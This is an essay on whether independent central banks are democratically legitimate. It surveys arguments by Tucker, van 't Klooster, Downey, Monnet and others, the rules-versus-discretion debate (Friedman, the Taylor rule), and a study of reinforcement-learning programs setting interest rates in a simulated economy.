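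Bank supervision meets the tests much less easily. Supervisors examine individual banks and can order them to take fewer risks. International standards call for supervisors to be independent, but their legal objectives are often as vague as "safety and soundness", and supervisors insist that they can't publish what they know about a bank's condition. Legislators therefore can't judge their work until a bank fails. Tucker calls this a "trust us" regime and considers it inconsistent with democratic values. He proposes that politicians set or approve a standard of resilience for supervisors to work to, meaning how much stress the financial system must be able to withstand while providing its core services.

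### Can any central bank pass?

In a 2020 review of *Unelected Power*, the political theorist Jens van 't Klooster questions how strictly to apply the list. He counts between 17 and more than 40 conditions, depending on how one treats the sub-points, and notes that Tucker presents them as necessary. An agency that could impose ruinous fines would then be illegitimate even if it met every other condition. Van 't Klooster finds it more plausible that meeting all the conditions is sufficient for legitimacy but not necessary.

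He also doubts that any central bank can avoid big distributive choices. Tucker allows monetary policy to affect who gets what, as long as the mandate specifies how officials should handle those choices. But fighting inflation reduces employment, and mandates do not specify how many job losses are acceptable. After Britain voted to leave the European Union in 2016, the pound fell and the Bank of England expected inflation to exceed its target. It decided against raising rates to prevent this, arguing that doing so would have put 250,000 more people out of work.

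Since the financial crisis of 2007–8, central banks have also bought huge amounts of bonds to lower long-term interest rates, a policy called quantitative easing. The Bank of England estimated that its purchases increased the wealth of the poorest tenth of British households by about £3,000 each, and that of the richest tenth by £350,000. These figures don't show whether relative inequality rose, because the richest households already owned far more. But with gains this uneven, it is hard to say the policy had no big distributive consequences.

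### Letting elected governments weigh the trade

If central bankers inevitably make political choices, one response is to end their independence. The economist Paul Samuelson told Congress in 1964 that America had no place for a central bank "answerable for its decisions and conduct only to its own discretion". In *The Ethics of Delegating Monetary Policy* (2020), van 't Klooster uses the term "Samuelson's principle" for the view that political choices must ultimately stay with elected officials, who can hold experts to account and reverse their decisions.

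He rejects the principle for three reasons. There are too few elected officials to make every political choice, and a strict ban would rule out independent competition authorities and even prevent politicians from leaving the conduct of a war to the military. Politicians may also want to delegate because they know they lack the time or expertise to decide well. Finally, the principle itself restricts democracy, because it would forbid voters and their representatives to have an independent central bank even if they preferred one.

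Van 't Klooster considers the last reason decisive, and it is the strongest. The other two count against requiring politicians to make every decision themselves, but Samuelson's principle requires only that they can reverse decisions. A government can let its generals run a war and still overrule them. Even the last reason has a limit, because a government that delegates power in a way its successors can't undo takes the same choice away from future voters.

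In place of the principle, van 't Klooster proposes a comparison that elected governments must make and defend. Economic policy stays with them unless they have a good argument for delegating it, because elections give them authority to act when citizens disagree, and the need to win votes makes them consider people's interests. A government that wants to delegate must first establish which policies would no longer be available to it, and which of those it would have wanted to use. He calls this a loss of economic sovereignty. The government must then show that policy would improve enough to make up for the loss, which means explaining what it counts as good policy and why the delegate would do better.

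There is no formula for this comparison, but any justification must rest on plausible evidence and reasonable moral beliefs. A government could not, for example, defend central bank independence as a favour to the financial industry. Legislators make the final judgement, and voters who disagree can vote them out.

Tucker wants politicians to make the big distributive choices before they delegate, while van 't Klooster would let a government leave some of those choices to a delegate for good enough reasons. In *Central Banks*, van 't Klooster (2025) argues that no neat boundary separates technical decisions from political ones. Officials first turn a general mandate into measurable objectives, then choose a strategy, set the interest rate, and decide which assets to trade. Setting the rate comes closest to being a technical decision, but even then officials must act on incomplete knowledge.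 How much of this to leave to them is itself a matter for democratic debate.

### Why the European Central Bank needs reform

Before 2008, defenders of the ECB could argue that governments lost little by delegating. The ECB had essentially one tool, the short-term interest rate, which was too blunt to favour particular firms or countries. Few people disputed its aim of stable prices, and its officials had the right expertise for that job. Van 't Klooster argues that this defence no longer works, though he takes no position on whether it was ever good enough.

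During the euro crisis, the ECB bought €185 billion of Greek, Irish, Italian, Portuguese and Spanish government bonds. It also wrote to national leaders advising them on contentious matters such as labour law. By the end of 2018 it had spent €2.6 trillion on quantitative easing. The company bonds it bought included those of oil and gas firms, car manufacturers, the airline Ryanair and an Austrian gambling company, but it bought none from sustainable energy companies.

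Van 't Klooster accepts that governments might have taken the same emergency measures. Governments lose more when the ECB controls the later tools, because it can aim them at particular countries or industries. A government trying to reduce inequality or fossil-fuel use might want to use these tools itself, or at least not have the central bank working against it.

He also doubts that central bankers are especially good at these newer tasks. In a study of 20 central banks between 1950 and 2000, 47 percent of board members had never worked outside finance or bureaucracy. Those from finance preferred higher interest rates than those from government. Such careers may suit a narrow inflation mandate, but they are poor preparation for deciding which industries should get cheap credit. The mandate also distorts the discussion, because officials worried about inequality have to present it as a concern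 about price stability.

Van 't Klooster concludes that elected governments must reform the arrangement. They could write more goals into the mandate and explain how to weigh them, take a larger part in choosing tools and settling conflicts between goals, or broaden the expertise and careers of central bankers. He expects them to need some combination of these. De Boer and van 't Klooster argue that courts can't do this for them, because judges either accept whatever the ECB has decided or end up making its policy themselves.

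Van 't Klooster's later work suggests that governments may lose less control than this implies. He notes that central banks often follow political opinion. Under President Trump, for example, the Federal Reserve stayed out of an international network of central banks concerned with climate change. A few days after Joe Biden's election in 2020, it announced that it would join. But this informal alignment is unreliable, and it leaves voters unsure whom to hold responsible.

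Tucker also thinks central banks have acquired too much power, but his remedy is different. In The Regulatory Review, he argued that they should not try to steer credit at all, which would bring their work closer to meeting his tests. Van 't Klooster replies that governments may be unable to provide enough housing or move quickly away from fossil fuels without help from their central banks.

Narrow powers may also be hard to maintain in a crisis. Tucker observes that a central bank must pursue its mandate as far as the law allows, while politicians have few comparable duties. Politicians can avoid unpopular decisions on taxes and spending, knowing the central bank will have to act. He admits that his principles for delegation do not solve this problem.

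### What a new delegate would have to meet

Blinder argues that a new delegate should work in a field where technical skill and a long view matter more than value judgments. Congress would set its goals and could revoke its authority. The delegate would have to explain its decisions, and its leaders would be political appointees. An AI system could do much of the technical work, but under these conditions the leaders would still have to be people whom politicians have chosen and can remove for cause.

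Tucker's conditions are stricter. An AI that reset taxes or benefits would face his limit on distributive choices, however well it performed. He also assumes that the delegate is a group of people. He requires a committee of equals to make the decisions, and he objects to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, partly because a single official holds too much of its power. A single AI system would concentrate power in the same way. Its designers would also need something other than a desire for esteem to keep it to its mandate. If van 't Klooster is right that Tucker's conditions are sufficient rather than necessary, a good enough substitute might be acceptable.

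Van 't Klooster's framework does not require the delegate to be human. An elected government would have to say which policies it was giving up and give plausible evidence that the delegate would make better ones. It would also have to justify the arrangement again if the delegate acquired new tools or began to pursue different aims, as the ECB did.

Berman and McNamara would ask for clear benefits and a full national debate before any transfer of power. Even then, they would want decisions that the public could follow and the same democratic control as for other policies. A minister could use an AI system as an adviser, or let it make routine adjustments under supervision, but could not give it the independence of a central bank.

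## The democratic case against central bank independence

Tucker's conditions mainly govern how a legislature hands over a power and what its delegate may do with it. The political theorist Leah Downey is more concerned with how delegation affects the legislature itself. She argues that legislators who stop making a certain kind of decision gradually lose the ability to make it, even if their delegate always obeys the law.

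### Losing a power that remains on paper

Like most defenders of central banks, Downey (2021), in *Democratizing Money*, starts from the premises that modern government needs experts and that in a democracy elected officials should decide which policies people live under. Legislatures usually try to satisfy both by writing a mandate, leaving experts free to act within it, and checking afterwards that they complied. But no mandate covers everything, so the experts have to settle some questions that legislators might have settled. Downey argues that these choices eventually limit what a legislature can do and even what its members can imagine doing.

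Suppose a parliament sets an inflation target by law and leaves it unchanged for thirty years. By then, hardly any member has had to say how many lost jobs they would accept to bring inflation down by a point. Most of the people who could advise them work at the central bank. Parliament could still repeal the law, but its members wouldn't know what to replace it with. In *Against Increased Central Bank Independence in Australia*, the Australian legal scholar Shireen Morris (2025) borrows Downey's term "atrophy" for this kind of decline.

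This is why Downey thinks that transparency and obedience to the mandate are not enough. Legislators can spend decades reading a central bank's published reasons and confirming that it broke no rules, without making a single decision about monetary policy. In 2019 the Federal Reserve reviewed its strategy through a programme called Fed Listens, in which its officials toured the country, held public events and consulted academics. They did not invite Congress, the one body that can force the Fed to act differently.

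Downey gave a British example in The Rhodes Center Podcast's *Independent from who exactly?* (2025). A member of Parliament asked Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, about changing how the Bank pays interest on the money commercial banks keep there. Downey found Bailey's written reply dismissive. Members who want a change would now need the confidence to legislate against the governor's advice, which a legislature out of practice is unlikely to have.

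Downey's claim is plausible but hard to test, because weak legislatures may delegate more. In *The Origins of the Modern Era of the Federal Reserve*, James Galbraith draws on his years as a congressional economist in the 1970s and 1980s, and he thinks legislators with the confidence and competence to oversee the Fed have always been rare. Congress also writes a budget every year, and Downey still has a very low opinion of how it does so. She blames this partly on how much else Congress has delegated, but the example suggests that practice alone doesn't make a legislature good at a task.

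### What Downey would change

Downey proposes that legislators use their power over monetary policy often enough to keep it, an approach she calls iterative governance. She suggests two reforms for the United States. The first is regular re-chartering, in which Congress would periodically have to renew the laws that set up the monetary system, including the Federal Reserve, and could change the terms each time. The second is annual credit guidance, modelled on the yearly votes on government spending, through which Congress would steer how much credit the financial system creates and where it goes.

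Credit matters here because commercial banks create most of a country's money. When a bank makes a loan, it adds the sum to the borrower's account, and that deposit is new money. If Congress never discusses credit, the banks and the Fed decide which activities get it. Under Downey's plan, Congress might make mortgages cheaper and loans to private equity funds more expensive. According to Chris Hughes's review, *Banking on Democracy*, her book *Our Money* (2024) also suggests that Congress could favour green technology, a border wall or a military campaign. So the plan isn't tied to one party's aims, although most of Downey's other proposals come from the left. Dominic Pino's *Should Politicians Control the Money Supply?* (2025) lists several of them, including personal accounts at the Fed, regional Fed banks that act as development banks, and an end to money creation by private banks.

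Experts would still have plenty to do, because Downey thinks officials need discretion, though not autonomy. They can work out how to carry out an instruction while the legislature continues to revise it.

Downey does not want to give this power to a president. In 2025 Donald Trump tried to dismiss a Federal Reserve governor, Lisa Cook, and threatened to dismiss the chair. Vice President JD Vance defended the administration's efforts by arguing that the people should control monetary policy through those they elect. Downey replied on The Rhodes Center Podcast that democratic theorists have warned for centuries against concentrating power in one person, and that the US Constitution gives Congress control of money for this reason. She said that if the administration wanted democracy, it would ask Congress for a new Federal Reserve Act. She was also irritated by opponents of Trump who responded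 by defending the Fed exactly as it is.

### Better deliberation or more power

Éric Monnet, an economic historian, agrees with Downey that central banks cannot get enough democratic legitimacy from their mandates, but he would leave the final decisions with them. He compares a central bank to an insurer because banks and governments rely on it for money when others are reluctant to lend. A law cannot specify in advance whom a central bank should rescue and on what terms, just as an insurance contract cannot list every disaster. Legislators could avoid this vagueness only by writing a rule so exact that the bank had almost no discretion.

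Monnet therefore wants the European Union to set up a European Credit Council, whose economists would advise the European Parliament much as the Congressional Budget Office advises the US Congress. The ECB has more than 400 full-time economists, while the Parliament usually commissions four reports from outside experts to prepare for each quarterly hearing with the bank. The council would give the Parliament its own analysis, including alternatives to the ECB's policy and the likely effects on public debt and investment.

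Suppose the council proposed that the ECB lend more cheaply to banks that finance home insulation. The ECB could refuse, but it would have to explain how the plan conflicted with price stability. It could still raise interest rates without anyone's approval. Monnet wants to keep that independence because a government that controlled money creation could use it to win elections, by funding favoured projects or making credit cheap for particular voters. He also warns against copying the credit councils that several countries set up after the Second World War, which were secretive and largely escaped parliamentary control.

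Downey replied that Monnet's plan improves the discussion but leaves the same people in charge. Central bankers could hear excellent arguments from all sides and still choose badly or arbitrarily. If elected officials directed policy with poor information, they might make foolish decisions, but the system would be democratic. She also questioned Monnet's hope that central bankers will serve the public good rather than please the government. She asked who defines the public good if neither the mandate nor the elected government does, and argued that democracy would be unnecessary if a few experts could identify it without politics.

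In her view, good deliberation tends to follow from power. She cites the political theorist Daniela Cammack, who suggests that ancient Athenians talked so much about politics because so many of them had the right to decide. Likewise, if members of the European Parliament could direct the ECB, they would want good advice and might set up something like Monnet's council to get it.

The American experience counts against the simplest version of this argument. Congress can already rewrite the Federal Reserve Act by passing an ordinary law, yet Downey herself complains that it seldom thinks hard about monetary policy, so having the power is evidently not enough. She would answer that members must also be required to use it, which is the purpose of annual guidance and re-chartering.

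Monnet believes his plan would fit within Europe's existing constitutional framework because the council would only advise. Giving the Parliament power over the ECB would require amending the treaties, which is much harder. The two proposals could also work in sequence, since a parliament with its own economists would be better prepared to give instructions later.

### Who gains when interest rates change

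The critics' case is stronger if monetary policy has large effects on how money is distributed. A rise of one percentage point in interest rates adds about £2,000 a year to the cost of a £200,000 variable-rate mortgage and brings up to £500 a year to a household with £50,000 in savings. If a commercial bank passes on less than the full rise to savers, it keeps the difference.

Morris argues that rate rises cause two large transfers, from borrowers to banks and from workers to owners of capital. The second happens because higher rates slow the economy, so some workers lose their jobs and the rest find it harder to ask for higher pay. She compares central bank independence with a bill of rights, since both put certain decisions beyond the reach of the majority. She argues that independence needs a stronger justification because it mostly protects people who are already powerful, whereas a bill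 of rights is meant to protect vulnerable minorities.

Van 't Klooster cites estimates from Bunn, Pugh and Yeates (2018) that quantitative easing, in which a central bank buys bonds, gave the richest tenth of British households more than a hundred times as much in pounds as the poorest tenth. This is good evidence that a central bank's decisions can have large and very uneven effects, but weaker evidence for Morris's argument, which concerns rate rises. Bond-buying enriched the wealthy by raising the price of their assets, and higher interest rates tend to lower those prices. So a rate rise may benefit a bank's shareholders through the bank's lending while reducing the value of their houses and bonds.

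The effect on workers also varies. Mark Blyth, who hosts the podcast, believes the Fed let the economy run hotter than usual during Trump's first term and that this raised wages for the lowest-paid 40 percent. That would fit Morris's account, though other things may have raised wages too. But Galbraith, himself a critic of the Fed, thinks the rate rises it began in March 2022 had no perceptible effect on growth or employment.

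A more direct transfer is the interest that central banks pay on commercial banks' deposits, which rises with the policy rate. On The Rhodes Center Podcast, Blyth put Britain's payments at £25 billion, when the government had a £50 billion budget shortfall. According to Downey, the American version began with a law Congress passed in about 2006. Banks had complained that having to hold deposits at the Fed without interest was a kind of tax. After the 2008 crisis, the Fed used the payments to keep control of interest rates while it bought huge amounts of bonds.

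This example supports Downey's argument better than the figures on bond-buying do. In principle, a central bank could pay interest on only part of these deposits and still set the same policy rate, so the size of the payment is partly a separate choice from the rate. Most voters would probably regard £25 billion as a matter for the budget, yet officials treat it as a technical part of monetary policy.

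Morris suggests two ways to control inflation that would hurt borrowers and workers less. The first is compulsory saving, which John Maynard Keynes proposed in 1940. Instead of paying more interest to banks, households would put money into accounts that they could not touch until inflation had fallen, so they would spend less for now but keep the money. The second is a government guarantee of a job for anyone who wants one. Legislators would have to approve either scheme, so they would again share responsibility for fighting inflation. Morris wants the central bank and the elected government to check each other, with the government keeping ultimate control, but she does not want to abolish independence.

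Leaving interest rates alone also has distributive effects, because inflation hurts people whose pay or savings don't keep up with prices. Van 't Klooster points out that democratic objections to central banks tend to be selective. Commercial bankers are also unelected, and their decisions about who can borrow can change a person's life. Downey accepts this and wants elected officials to have more say over private credit too. But someone who is content to leave lending to commercial banks needs a reason to object to central bankers other than that they are unelected.

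### Does Congress already govern the Fed?

In Bloomberg View's *How Congress Governs the Federal Reserve* (2017), the political scientist Sarah Binder and the investor Mark Spindel call the Fed's independence from Congress a myth. They say the two institutions depend on each other. The Fed needs Congress's support to keep its powers, and Congress needs the Fed to steer the economy and take the blame when things go wrong.

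Binder and Spindel counted 18 major episodes in which Congress changed the Federal Reserve Act during the Fed's first century. Between 1947 and 2014, 333 members of Congress introduced 879 bills on the Fed's powers, structure or governance, or about 13 a year. Few became law, but Binder and Spindel believe such bills serve as warnings to Fed officials of what may happen if they disappoint Congress. In slides based on their book, *The Myth of Independence*, they report that between 1973 and 2014 members introduced more bills in the quarter after the Fed raised interest rates.

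Records of the Fed's meetings suggest that officials noticed. By 1996 they were privately discussing a 2 percent inflation target. Alan Greenspan, then the chair, warned that news of it would cause trouble. He said that in a democracy "we as unelected officials do not have the right to make that decision", and predicted that Congress would change the Fed's mandate if they tried. In 2009 Barney Frank, a senior House Democrat, objected that announcing an inflation target during a recession would suggest the Fed didn't care about jobs. The Fed waited to announce one until 2012, when it expected less resistance.

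Galbraith describes a more deliberate threat from 1982, when unemployment passed 10 percent. Passing a new law was out of the question, so he drafted two resolutions for members of Congress. One called for lower long-term interest rates and the other for lower real (inflation-adjusted) rates. If critics attacked one, members could turn to the other. The resolutions were meant to worry the Fed, and they worked well enough that its congressional liaison came to ask what would make the problem go away. Galbraith replied that lower interest rates would help. Rates soon fell, though he admits nobody can be sure why. Paul Volcker, the Fed's chair, had told colleagues that year to expect legislation if they got policy wrong.

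Hughes uses similar evidence against Downey. Since 1980, Congress has changed which banks the Fed regulates, how it supervises them, and how it carries out monetary policy. Congress has also required stress tests, which check whether banks could survive a severe downturn. Hughes thinks the Fed is not fundamentally undemocratic, because Congress gave it a mission and the means to pursue it, and holds it to account over the long run. Hughes would still have Congress improve the Fed, for example by requiring banks to hold more capital or by giving the Fed a more independent inspector general.

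He also cites the Fed's frequent contact with elected politicians. Greenspan urged President Bill Clinton to cut the deficit, supported tax cuts, and favoured privatising Social Security. Hughes offers this as evidence of a two-way dialogue, but it can also support Downey's argument. Congress had not asked Greenspan to decide any of this, and a central banker with his prestige could influence what politicians thought possible.

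Binder and Spindel's evidence is also mixed. Congress has kept much more power over the Fed than a reader of Downey might expect, but members tend to ignore the Fed when the economy is doing well and attack it when it isn't. They threaten the Fed to change its behaviour without voting for a different policy, so voters can't tell what their representatives wanted. In 2015 Congress took money from the Fed's capital surplus to pay for roads because members did not want to raise the petrol tax. These uses of power are not the regular, open steering that Downey has in mind.

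### Would legislators do better?

Hughes thinks that more frequent steering would make government less effective because legislators have too many problems to deal with. He also doubts that Congress should choose which competition cases to bring or how inspectors test food. This is a fair objection to detailed control, but Downey would let officials keep their discretion. The objection is weaker against asking Congress once a year which broad uses of credit it wants to encourage.

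Pino argues that Downey never shows that elected politicians would make better monetary policy. Countries with more independent central banks have tended to have lower inflation, without slower growth. He admits this is only a correlation but finds it persuasive, particularly alongside New Zealand's fall in inflation after its 1989 reform. He also cites recordings of President Richard Nixon pressing the Fed chair, Arthur Burns, to loosen policy before the 1972 election. Burns did so, and inflation rose afterward.

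Downey could reply that Nixon was a president working in private, and that she would give the power to a legislature that debates in public. This answers only part of the objection, because House members run every two years and would have at least as much reason as Nixon to want low interest rates before an election.

Pino's other main argument is Kydland and Prescott's proof that choosing the best policy at each moment can lead to too much inflation. He recognises that this proof supports fixed rules, which a committee using its own judgement doesn't follow. He favours independent committees because he thinks they come closest to following a rule in practice. This is also a claim about how people behave, so it depends on the same kind of evidence as his first argument.

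Downey doesn't accept that economic results should settle the matter. According to Just Money's *Current Scholarship*, she concludes that the supposed economic benefits of independence don't outweigh its harm to democracy. But the size of those benefits still matters to her conclusion. Many people might accept an extra half a point of inflation under a legislature in return for more control, but they would probably object to five points. Pino adds that voters hate inflation more than almost anything else, so they might well choose to keep an independent central bank if Congress asked them.

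Re-chartering would give them that choice and is easier to reconcile with the commitment argument than annual guidance. If Congress reviewed the Fed's charter every fifteen years, say, and changes took effect only after a delay, the Fed's independence would still outlast most of the wage deals and loans that depend on it. However, lenders would become nervous as a review approached.

Annual credit guidance would keep bringing the temptation back. If Congress made loans cheaper for favoured industries, those industries would borrow and spend more, and the committee would have to raise interest rates for everyone else to keep inflation on target. Members of Congress could then blame the Fed for the higher rates while taking credit for the cheaper loans.

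## Replacing the committee with a formula or a machine

Downey wants legislators to steer monetary policy more often. An earlier group of economists, just as suspicious of powerful central bankers, wanted legislators to set it in advance by enacting a procedure that officials would have to follow. Policy could then adjust quickly without anyone at the central bank choosing the response.

### A rule that legislators can read

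The idea took shape at the University of Chicago. In *Rules versus Authorities in Monetary Policy* (1936), Henry Simons argued that a democracy should seldom give administrators wide discretion, and never over money. He proposed a rule of keeping an index of wholesale prices stable. *Friedman and the Bernanke-Taylor Debate on Rules versus Constrained Discretion* (Dellas and Tavlas, 2016) explains that the government would run a budget deficit to put money into circulation when prices fell, and a surplus to withdraw money when they rose. Simons thought the public could easily understand such a rule.

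His student Milton Friedman (1962), in *Capitalism and Freedom*, came to think a price target was the wrong kind of rule. Officials do not control prices directly, so a price target leaves them free to choose their methods and to blame others when they miss. Friedman wanted a law about something they could control, the stock of money (currency plus bank deposits). The Federal Reserve would make it grow at a fixed rate of between 3 and 5 percent a year, month by month, whatever was happening in the economy. American output had grown by a little over 3 percent a year since 1867, so he expected this to keep prices roughly stable. He cared less about the exact rate than about choosing one and keeping to it.

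Friedman's main evidence was the Great Depression. Between July 1929 and March 1933, the US money stock fell by a third as banks failed, although the Fed had the power to prevent it. In a lecture, *A Program for Monetary Stability* (1965), he recalled that the head of the New York Fed had pleaded for bond purchases that would have helped. A committee that had recently grown from five members to twelve kept voting down his proposals.

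Friedman held that a system is bad if a few people's mistakes can do so much damage, even when the mistakes are excusable, so he did not conclude that the Fed needed better people. In a 1951 letter that Dellas and Tavlas quote, he wrote that a wise central banker must be ready to do the opposite of what everyone else is doing, and that people seldom get or keep such jobs that way.

Friedman repeated the point to Congress in 1964. He testified that American monetary policy had depended to an extraordinary degree on "accidents of personality", according to *The Federal Reserve System After Fifty Years* (1964), a House Subcommittee on Domestic Finance staff report on the hearings. Charles Vanik, a Democratic congressman from Ohio, objected instead that the Fed's decisions looked arbitrary without a known rule for when rates would rise or fall. If there were such a rule, he said, members of Congress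 "could argue with the reasoning that supports the rule".

Vanik's complaint contains the democratic case for rules. With a rule, legislators vote on the policy itself, whereas under central bank independence they vote on the aim and on who will pursue it. Anyone can also check afterwards whether officials followed the rule.

Friedman also explained why legislators should vote on a general rule rather than on each decision. A majority might vote to silence almost every unpopular speaker if it considered them one at a time, and still vote for free speech as a general principle. When people vote case by case, they don't consider how the whole series of decisions affects what people expect. Friedman argued that the same is true of monetary policy, which anticipated much of what Kydland and Prescott proved fifteen years later.

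Most economists of the time disagreed with Friedman. Hetzel's *Contributions of Milton Friedman to Economics* quotes Walter Heller, President Kennedy's chief economic adviser, who compared a fixed rule to locking a car's steering before a winding road. Friedman himself expected Congress to replace his rule as economists learned more.

### How money targets failed

Friedman's rule depends on a predictable link between money and spending. Total spending equals the amount of money multiplied by its velocity, the number of times a dollar changes hands in a year. If money grows by 4 percent and velocity stays the same, spending grows by 4 percent. But if people decide to hold more money and velocity falls by 4 percent, spending hardly changes. *In Old Chicago* traces the difference between Simons's rule and Friedman's to the two economists' different views of how stable such long-run relationships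 are.

In October 1979 the Fed, under Paul Volcker, began targeting money growth and let interest rates move freely. Rates reached about 20 percent, and inflation fell sharply. But from 1981 banks nationwide could pay interest on checking accounts, so people moved savings into them. The narrow measure of money, which consisted mainly of cash and checking accounts, grew fast though people didn't plan to spend much of it. Friedman warned that inflation would return, but it didn't. The Fed paid less attention to the measure from 1982 and stopped setting a target for it in 1987.

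Friedman had noted a smaller version of this problem in his lecture. The government had raised the legal ceiling on interest for savings deposits, and the resulting surge in deposits made the money figures hard to interpret. He blamed the ceilings and wanted to abolish them. Abolishing them may have been good banking policy, but the change to interest-bearing accounts disturbed the relationship his rule relied on.

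His supporters can fairly say that nobody tried the rule itself. An essay from the Hoover Institution describes Volcker's tight policy as "disguised as monetarism", and money growth was erratic. But following the rule more strictly would probably have done more harm. If the Fed had held narrow money to 4 percent growth while households were moving savings into checking accounts, less money would have been left for everyday spending during a deep recession.

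Britain had a similar experience earlier, after the Bank of England lifted its limits on bank lending in 1971. The Bank's economists had found a steady relationship between money, incomes and interest rates, and expected to control the money supply by changing interest rates. The money supply then grew much faster than their equations predicted. Charles Goodhart, an adviser at the Bank, concluded in a 1975 conference paper that a statistical regularity tends to collapse "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". This became known as Goodhart's law.

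The Bank next tried a scheme nicknamed the corset, which penalised banks whose interest-bearing deposits grew too quickly. Banks responded by arranging for companies to borrow directly from investors, so the lending continued but no longer appeared in the money figures. When the government ended the scheme in 1980, much of this lending returned to the banks' books. Margaret Thatcher's government had set a target of 7 to 11 percent for the growth of broad money that year, but it grew by close to 20 percent. By that measure policy was far too loose, yet Britain was in a severe recession and inflation was falling.

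A measure can mislead because a reform changes how people behave, as in 1971, or because people avoid whatever officials are measuring, as with the corset. (People could also learn to game a wellbeing survey.) A fixed formula cannot allow for either problem, so someone has to notice that the number no longer means what it did and persuade the legislature to amend the law.

### The Taylor rule

In 1993 John Taylor, an economist at Stanford University, published a formula that responds to events and doesn't use the money stock. It gives the policy rate directly:

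policy rate = r* + π + 0.5(π − π*) + 0.5y

π is inflation, π* is the inflation target, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output is above or below its normal level. r* is the neutral real rate, the interest rate minus inflation at which the economy neither speeds up nor slows down. Taylor set r* at 2 percent.

Suppose inflation is 4 percent, the target is 2 percent and output is 1 percent above normal. The formula gives an interest rate of 2 + 4 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 7.5 percent. If inflation rose to 5 percent, the rate would rise by 1.5 points, to 9 percent. The rate has to rise by more than inflation does, because otherwise borrowing would not become more expensive after adjusting for inflation.

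The arithmetic is easy, but nobody can observe the neutral rate or the normal level of output. Economists have to estimate both, and they often revise their estimates of the output gap substantially. If the neutral rate were 0.5 percent, the formula would give 6 percent in the example. If output were also 1 percent below normal rather than above it, the formula would give 5 percent. So a law that fixed the formula would still leave considerable power with whoever estimated the inputs. A member of Congress would also find it easier to explain to voters why inflation should be low than why the neutral real rate should be 2 percent.

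Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Fed from 2006 to 2014, raised the problem of unobserved inputs and also questioned the weights. Dellas and Tavlas report that he thought the Fed had in practice given the output gap a weight closer to 1 than to 0.5. In the first example, using a weight of 1 instead of 0.5 raises the prescribed interest rate from 7.5 to 8 percent.

Taylor argues that the Fed roughly followed his rule from 1985 to 2002, when inflation was low and recessions were mild. He thinks it kept rates too low from about 2003 and contributed to the housing bubble that ended in the 2008 financial crisis. The timing fits his account, but much else changed over those years. Whether the Fed departed from the rule at all also depends on the weights the rule gives to inflation and output, which are disputed.

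Taylor and Bernanke disagree more about how much a central bank should commit itself to than about arithmetic. Taylor says he wants the Fed to have an explicit strategy for setting its interest rate, but not to be bound to an equation. Bernanke favours "constrained discretion", in which the central bank has clear goals and does whatever it judges necessary to meet them. Taylor replies that a numerical goal is not a rule for the interest rate, and that a central bank with only a goal has tactics but no strategy.

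### Making the Fed explain its departures

One compromise is to let the committee choose the rate but require it to explain any departure from a published rule. In 1964 the Democrats on the House Subcommittee on Domestic Finance suggested a version of this. The president would publish guidelines that included the growth of the money supply, and the Fed would have to give written reasons whenever it diverged from them.

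Fifty years later the idea had mostly Republican support. A 2014 bill, which the Cato Institute welcomed, would have required the Fed to follow a rule, which would have been Taylor's unless the Fed chose another. The FORM Act of 2015 would have required the Fed, within 48 hours of a rate meeting, to send Congress its own formula for setting rates, compare it with Taylor's, and justify the differences. Congress's auditors would have checked whether the Fed had complied, and a failure would have led to a hearing and a wider audit of monetary policy.

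Janet Yellen, then the Fed's chair, called the bill a grave mistake. She argued that no simple formula could account for everything the committee had to consider, and that following one after the 2008 crisis would have kept more people out of work. She also objected that auditors' reviews would expose rate decisions to political pressure. The House passed the bill by 241 votes to 185, but the Senate never voted on it. The Financial CHOICE Act of 2017 contained a similar plan and also failed to become law.

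Yellen's objection to simple formulas is weaker against this bill than against a binding rule, because the bill would have let the Fed write its own formula and depart from it if it explained why. The objection to audits is stronger, because members of Congress could have used an audit to punish an unpopular rate rise while claiming to care only about procedure.

Supporters could keep the explanations and drop the audits. The Hoover Institution essay endorses a proposal by Charles Plosser, a former president of the Philadelphia Fed, under which the Fed would choose its own benchmark and its chair would explain any large departure to Congress. Since 2017 the Fed has usually included several simple rules in its reports to Congress, next to the rate it set. But it hasn't adopted any of them as its benchmark, so it doesn't have to justify departing from them.

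The inflation that followed the pandemic gave supporters of rules a better example than they had in 2015. In testimony to Congress, the Cato Institute (2025) blamed that inflation on the Fed's greater discretion. This leaves out supply shortages, but the Taylor rule would have indicated a need for higher rates by mid-2021. Inflation had reached 5 percent by then, and at that level the formula gives a rate of 6.5 percent even if the neutral rate is only 0.5 percent and output is 1 percent below normal. The Fed kept its rate near zero until March 2022 because it judged that the inflation would pass.

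### Letting a machine learn the rule

Researchers have also tried letting a computer find its own rule. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score for each, and gradually favours those that score well. Wang, Feinstein and Chen (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Monetary Policy Under Macroeconomic Uncertainty*, had such programs set interest rates in a simulated economy fitted to quarterly US data from 1955 to 2025.

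Each quarter, the program received figures for inflation, unemployment, the output gap and the current interest rate. In the standard version it could then raise the rate by half a point, cut it by half a point or leave it alone. The penalty for the quarter was

(inflation − 2)² + 0.5(unemployment − 4.5)² + 0.1(change in the rate)²

With inflation at 4 percent, unemployment at 5.5 percent and a half-point rate rise, the penalty would be 4 + 0.5 + 0.025, or about 4.5. Each run lasted up to twenty years, and the score was the total of the penalties, with later ones counting slightly less.

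The best method, tabular Q-learning, was also one of the simplest. It sorts economic conditions into 1,512 situations and learns from experience how well each action works in each one.

| Method | Average score (closer to zero is better) | Typical variation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular Q-learning | −615 | 310 |
| Deep Q-network (uses a neural network) | −681 | 438 |
| Taylor rule | −683 | 502 |
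| Never changing the rate | −715 | 409 |
| SARSA (another table-based method) | −786 | 447 |

Tabular Q-learning beat the Taylor rule by 68 points, mainly by keeping inflation closer to its target. That gap is small, given that scores varied by several hundred points between runs. Wang and colleagues call the difference between the top two methods negligible.

Never changing the rate scored only 33 points worse than the Taylor rule, although few economists would expect a real economy to do well with the same interest rate for twenty years. The simulation may therefore understate how much interest rates matter. The Fed tends to raise rates when it expects inflation, so high rates and high inflation often appear together in the historical data, which can make rate rises appear to do little in a simple statistical model.

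The simulated economy also had no public trying to predict what the program would do. Next quarter's inflation depended on current conditions and the current interest rate, so a policymaker would have faced no consequences for being untrustworthy. The experiment therefore can't test whether a machine would avoid inflation bias. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they trained and tested every method in the same unchanging model, and they recommend using such programs to advise central bankers rather than replace them.

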